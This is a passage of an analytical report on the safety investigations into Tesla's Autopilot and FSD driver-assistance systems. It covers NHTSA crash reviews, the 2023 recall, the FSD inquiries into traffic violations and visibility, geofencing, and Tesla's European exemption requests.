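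The 2018 crash in Mountain View, by contrast, happened on a freeway, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for, so a geofence would have made no difference. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and toward the end of a barrier while the driver was distracted. The NTSB listed Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

Tesla told investigators that limits on the operational design domain don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. This fits the driver's legal responsibility for the car, but safe use then depends on drivers knowing and respecting a limit that the car doesn't enforce. Associated Press (2024) reported that safety advocates had long worried about people using Autopilot on roads other than the limited-access highways it was designed for.

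The NTSB also asked NHTSA in 2017 to develop a way to check that carmakers had built in such limits. NHTSA had not done so by the time of the Delray Beach crash, and the NTSB named that as a contributing factor too.

### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022 it expanded the investigation to include how Autopilot affects the driver's supervision. The investigation covered about 2 million cars and ended in April 2024.

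Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, up to the end of August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly on. For 446, they used detailed evidence such as video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. The table combines both groups, using the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
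|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta, the earlier name for FSD (Supervised) | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

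NHTSA based its findings on 467 of the 956 crashes, those in the first three categories. It set aside the rest, including more than half of the fatal crashes, so the total is a poor measure of the harm Autopilot caused.

The frontal crashes are the best evidence on driver monitoring. In 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least 10 seconds, and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators examined drivers' reactions, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

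NHTSA points out that these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. That is strong evidence that the checks were too easy to pass, although crash records can't show how many other Autopilot users looked up and braked in time.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

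The crashes after accidental overrides had a different cause. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough would cancel Autopilot's automatic steering but not its cruise control, so the car kept its speed but no longer held its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. A driver watching the road could notice the drift, but had to do so quickly.

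NHTSA also tested other makers' systems and asked those companies for data. It called Tesla an outlier because the company combined weak checks on the driver with letting people use the system very freely. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

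NHTSA's closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

NHTSA criticized the combination of weak driver checks and permissive use, so Tesla could in principle have responded by monitoring drivers more strictly, restricting where Autopilot worked, or both.

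### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla chose stricter monitoring. On December 12, 2023, it recalled every US car with Autopilot, about 2 million in all, and changed the software remotely. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems and Tesla's remedy for each:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that the steering is off | An optional setting that makes a steering override cancel the cruise control too |
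| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls such as lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutoffs |
| Alerts are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes limited which roads Autopilot could be used on. Even for use off the highway, where a geofence would have been the obvious remedy, Tesla only placed more requirements on the driver.

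NHTSA opened a second inquiry on the day it closed the first, to find out whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software, although none involved a reported injury. In tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began to warn the driver.

NHTSA was also concerned that the setting meant to prevent confusion about the steering was off by default in recalled cars. Owners who turned it on could easily turn it off, even while driving.

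The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall don't show whether the recall worked. They average between four and five a month, compared with 18 a month in the last year of the original review, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types. But the later count was preliminary and included only cars that had received the update, and reports of some crashes may not have arrived yet.

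By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the software, about 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether it reduced crashes is still unsettled. The inquiry that began with NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years later.

Both the original investigation and the recall concerned Autopilot. NHTSA has two separate inquiries into FSD, and they are more relevant to whether a system should work on every road.

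### Red lights, opposing lanes and rail crossings

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports involve one of two failures. In the first, the car mishandles a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of this, plus six crashes in which a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there.

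In the second type of failure, the car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of cars doing this during a turn, crossing a double yellow line, or trying to turn the wrong way onto a road despite the signs. It also had reports of cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. Some complaints described more than one failure.

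In the Autopilot crashes, the car usually failed to react to something an attentive driver could see, but in these incidents FSD did something wrong that the driver may not have expected. In some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped and then pulled forward while the light was still red. A driver watching the road would have had no reason to intervene until the car moved. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD gives drivers enough time to supervise it.

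Gaze monitoring is less useful against such sudden mistakes, because a driver who is watching the road can still react too late. Preventing them takes better software, a clear signal of what the car is about to do, or a limit on where it can drive.

The inquiry also covers rail crossings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers told NBC News about problems at crossings, and four supplied video. NBC found seven more videos online. US senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited such incidents when they urged NHTSA to investigate. AutoGuide's *Oh, Look—Another Tesla FSD Failure NHTSA Needs To Investigate* reports that lawmakers wanted FSD restricted to specific roads and weather until Tesla could prove it safe. This is effectively the NTSB's first recommendation of 2017.

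Tesla has not fully solved the problem of its cars failing to stop for trains. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) describes an August incident in which a car running version 14.3.7, then the newest release, did not stop for flashing lights and a passing train, and the driver had to brake. Electrek had documented at least two similar cases earlier in the year.

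The violations inquiry still appears to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. Electrek (2026) reported that documented violations had reached 80 by December 2025. That month, NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD handles signals, signs and lane markings in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA moved the deadline for some of the crash data to late February and then to March 9. It granted Tesla more time again on March 20, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

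### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other FSD inquiry, into what happens when the cameras can't see well, has gone further. It began in October 2024 over four crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

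Tesla stopped using radar for driver assistance in stages from mid-2021, and as part of the change added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency was examining six more.

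The fatal crash happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona, where a Tesla hit a pedestrian in low sun. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later and began working on an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have helped in three of the nine crashes.

In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The visibility problem is therefore more relevant to stopped and slow vehicles than it appeared from the nine original crashes.

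Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminated the effect of glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, asks which cars have it, when Tesla installed it and what tests support the claim. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

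The July letter is the latest public step in the inquiry, and NHTSA does not appear to have obtained a recall by December 2026. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. Gaze monitoring alone can't solve that problem, because a driver may be watching the road and still not know that the cameras have stopped detecting the car ahead.

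### Which failures a highway geofence would exclude

Official inquiries have documented at least eight kinds of failure. The table shows whether a geofence limited to freeways would have prevented each one, and how much an attentive driver could do about it.

| Failure | Would a freeway geofence exclude it? | What an attentive driver could do |
|---|---|---|
| Truck crossing the road | Yes | Usually brake in time |
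| Running a red light | Yes | Brake, but perhaps with little warning |
| Entering an opposing lane | Yes | Steer back, but perhaps with little warning |
| Failing to stop at a rail crossing | Yes | Brake on seeing the lights or the train |
| Hitting a stopped vehicle | No | Usually brake or steer in time |
| Not seeing in glare, fog or dust | No | Take over, if the driver can see better than the car |
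| Losing grip on a wet road | No | Slow down beforehand |
| Drifting after an accidental override | No | Steer back within a few seconds |

A freeway geofence would have excluded nearly everything in the traffic-violations inquiry. But most of the crash types in the Autopilot investigation can happen on freeways, as can all the conditions in the visibility inquiry. NHTSA's published figures don't break down the 467 Autopilot crashes by road type, so it is unclear how many a geofence would have prevented.

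GM's map now includes undivided highways and roads with junctions, so keeping the system to mapped roads no longer rules out all the failures in the upper half of the table. A Ford can still steer on ordinary streets in hands-required mode, but BlueCruise doesn't respond to red lights there, so the driver has to stop for every one. FSD handles most red lights correctly, which gives drivers a reason to stop checking.

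Weather needs a separate limit. GM's first version of Super Cruise worked only on mapped roads and was also designed to hand back control in sun glare and heavy rain. FSD's visibility warnings have a similar purpose. Such a limit works only if the car detects the condition, and NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to do so.

The BlueCruise investigations fit this division. Shepardson reported in March 2026 that NHTSA had three pending. One is an engineering analysis of Mustang Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024, which began in January 2025 and grew out of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. It concerns stopped vehicles on highways, a hazard that Ford's geofence can't exclude. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. Ford says BlueCruise works on 97 percent of US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals, so there are few places where its hands-free mode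 could run a red light.

The BlueCruise crashes also show that replacing torque sensing with a camera did not fully satisfy the NTSB's second recommendation. Besides its 2026 recommendations to Ford, the NTSB said the US urgently needed performance standards for driver monitoring, citing weaknesses found in both BlueCruise crashes and in earlier investigations. Nine years after the NTSB first asked carmakers for better monitoring, no federal rule specifies how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver.

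### Europe's rules and Tesla's exemptions

US carmakers can release a Level 2 system without approval, and NHTSA intervenes only if it later suspects a defect. In Europe, a maker needs approval first. UN Regulation 171, on "driver control assistance systems", contains the main rules for Level 2 cars. It governs how the car monitors the driver, when the car must ask for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, and which maneuvers it may start by itself.

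Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules, provided that the maker shows it is at least as safe. Tesla asked for five:

1. On highways, FSD could start maneuvers by itself and stop asking for hands on the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver.
2. It could do the same on all other roads.
3. It could start a maneuver even if the car has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already warning the driver.
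4. It could corner harder than the rules allow.
5. It could exceed the speed limit it has detected, in order to match the traffic.

Granting the first two requests would settle the question of road limits in Tesla's favor, provided the system monitors the driver's gaze. The third request is harder to defend, because Tesla's safety case relies on the driver as well as the software, yet Tesla asks that a warning from the driver monitor not restrict the car.

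The third exemption could be useful when a lane is about to end, because a car that won't merge while its driver is looking away may have to stop in traffic. But Tesla's request also covers optional lane changes, such as passing a slow truck. Those could wait until the driver looks up, and GM designed Super Cruise to wait.

Tesla's evidence that drivers are attentive before lane changes also comes from its North American driver monitoring system. If the European version gives warnings at different times, the share of lane changes preceded by a warning will differ.

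For the fourth request, Tesla reports that FSD had 55 to 75 percent fewer instances of sideways acceleration of at least 3 m/s² than people driving Teslas manually. This suggests that FSD would seldom reach such acceleration if allowed to, but it doesn't measure how safe the car is when it does.

Tesla examined 708 randomly selected cases in Europe where FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This shows that FSD usually stays within the speed of other drivers, but it doesn't show that their speed is safe. In Philadelphia, driving well above a work-zone limit contributed to two deaths. A system that follows the speed of traffic would also speed through a work zone if other drivers did.

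The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, handled Tesla's application. Under Article 39, a national authority can grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other EU countries can choose to accept it, but EU-wide approval requires authorization by the European Commission, with a vote by the member states.

By July 2026, customers in five European countries were using FSD, and Tesla's Dutch manual no longer told them to keep their hands on the wheel. RDW had evidently accepted Tesla's case, at least provisionally, including some form of hands-free driving. Availability in only five countries suggests that the system did not yet have EU-wide approval. This evidence doesn't show whether RDW granted the third exemption, the most important one for driver monitoring, as Tesla had worded it.

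A European approval means the regulator judged the evidence sufficient under the law, and RDW had access to data that outsiders lack. The approval is still weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### Why investigations don't give crash rates

NHTSA investigates cars that already appear to have a problem. Its files consist of crashes and complaints, not a sample of ordinary driving, so they can show that a failure happens, and often why, but not how many times it happens per mile.

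The violations inquiry counted 58 incidents across 2.88 million cars, or about one for every 50,000 cars. This ratio is almost useless for estimating risk, because most drivers who brake in time at a red light never report it to NHTSA, and many of the cars may seldom have used FSD. The later increase to 80 incidents could be due to FSD getting worse, people driving more miles with it, or news of the inquiry encouraging more drivers to complain.

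Dividing the six red-light crashes by the more than 700 million miles that Tesla's customers drove off the highway with FSD in 2025 would give a low but unreliable crash rate, because the crashes may not all have happened that year and the federal reports leave out minor ones. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which people driving similar cars run red lights and crash.

In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA wrote that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, even severe ones. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. NHTSA therefore looked at how the crashes happened, such as how long the hazard was visible, instead of comparing the makers' crash rates.

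Such evidence can be enough for a recall. If one part of a car's design creates an unreasonable risk that the maker can fix, a regulator doesn't have to show that the car is more dangerous than a human driver overall. FSD could reduce total crashes and still need a recall for running red lights.

The lack of a recall does not prove safety either. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. None of the inquiries described here concerns Super Cruise, but this is only weak evidence in GM's favor.

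Individual crash investigations have the same limit. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, counted 46 special NHTSA investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems over a decade, more than a dozen of them fatal. The agency picks such cases because they may be informative, so the number of investigations depends partly on its interests and staffing.

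NHTSA has now asked Tesla for some of the missing information. In its July 2026 letter on visibility, it requested Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, divided between FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving, and details of every relevant crash in which FSD was on during the last 15 seconds before the crash. With complete answers, NHTSA could estimate how often FSD crashes in poor visibility per mile driven. To compare that rate with manual driving, it would also need to know how many miles people drove in glare, fog or dust in each mode, which the mileage request doesn't cover.
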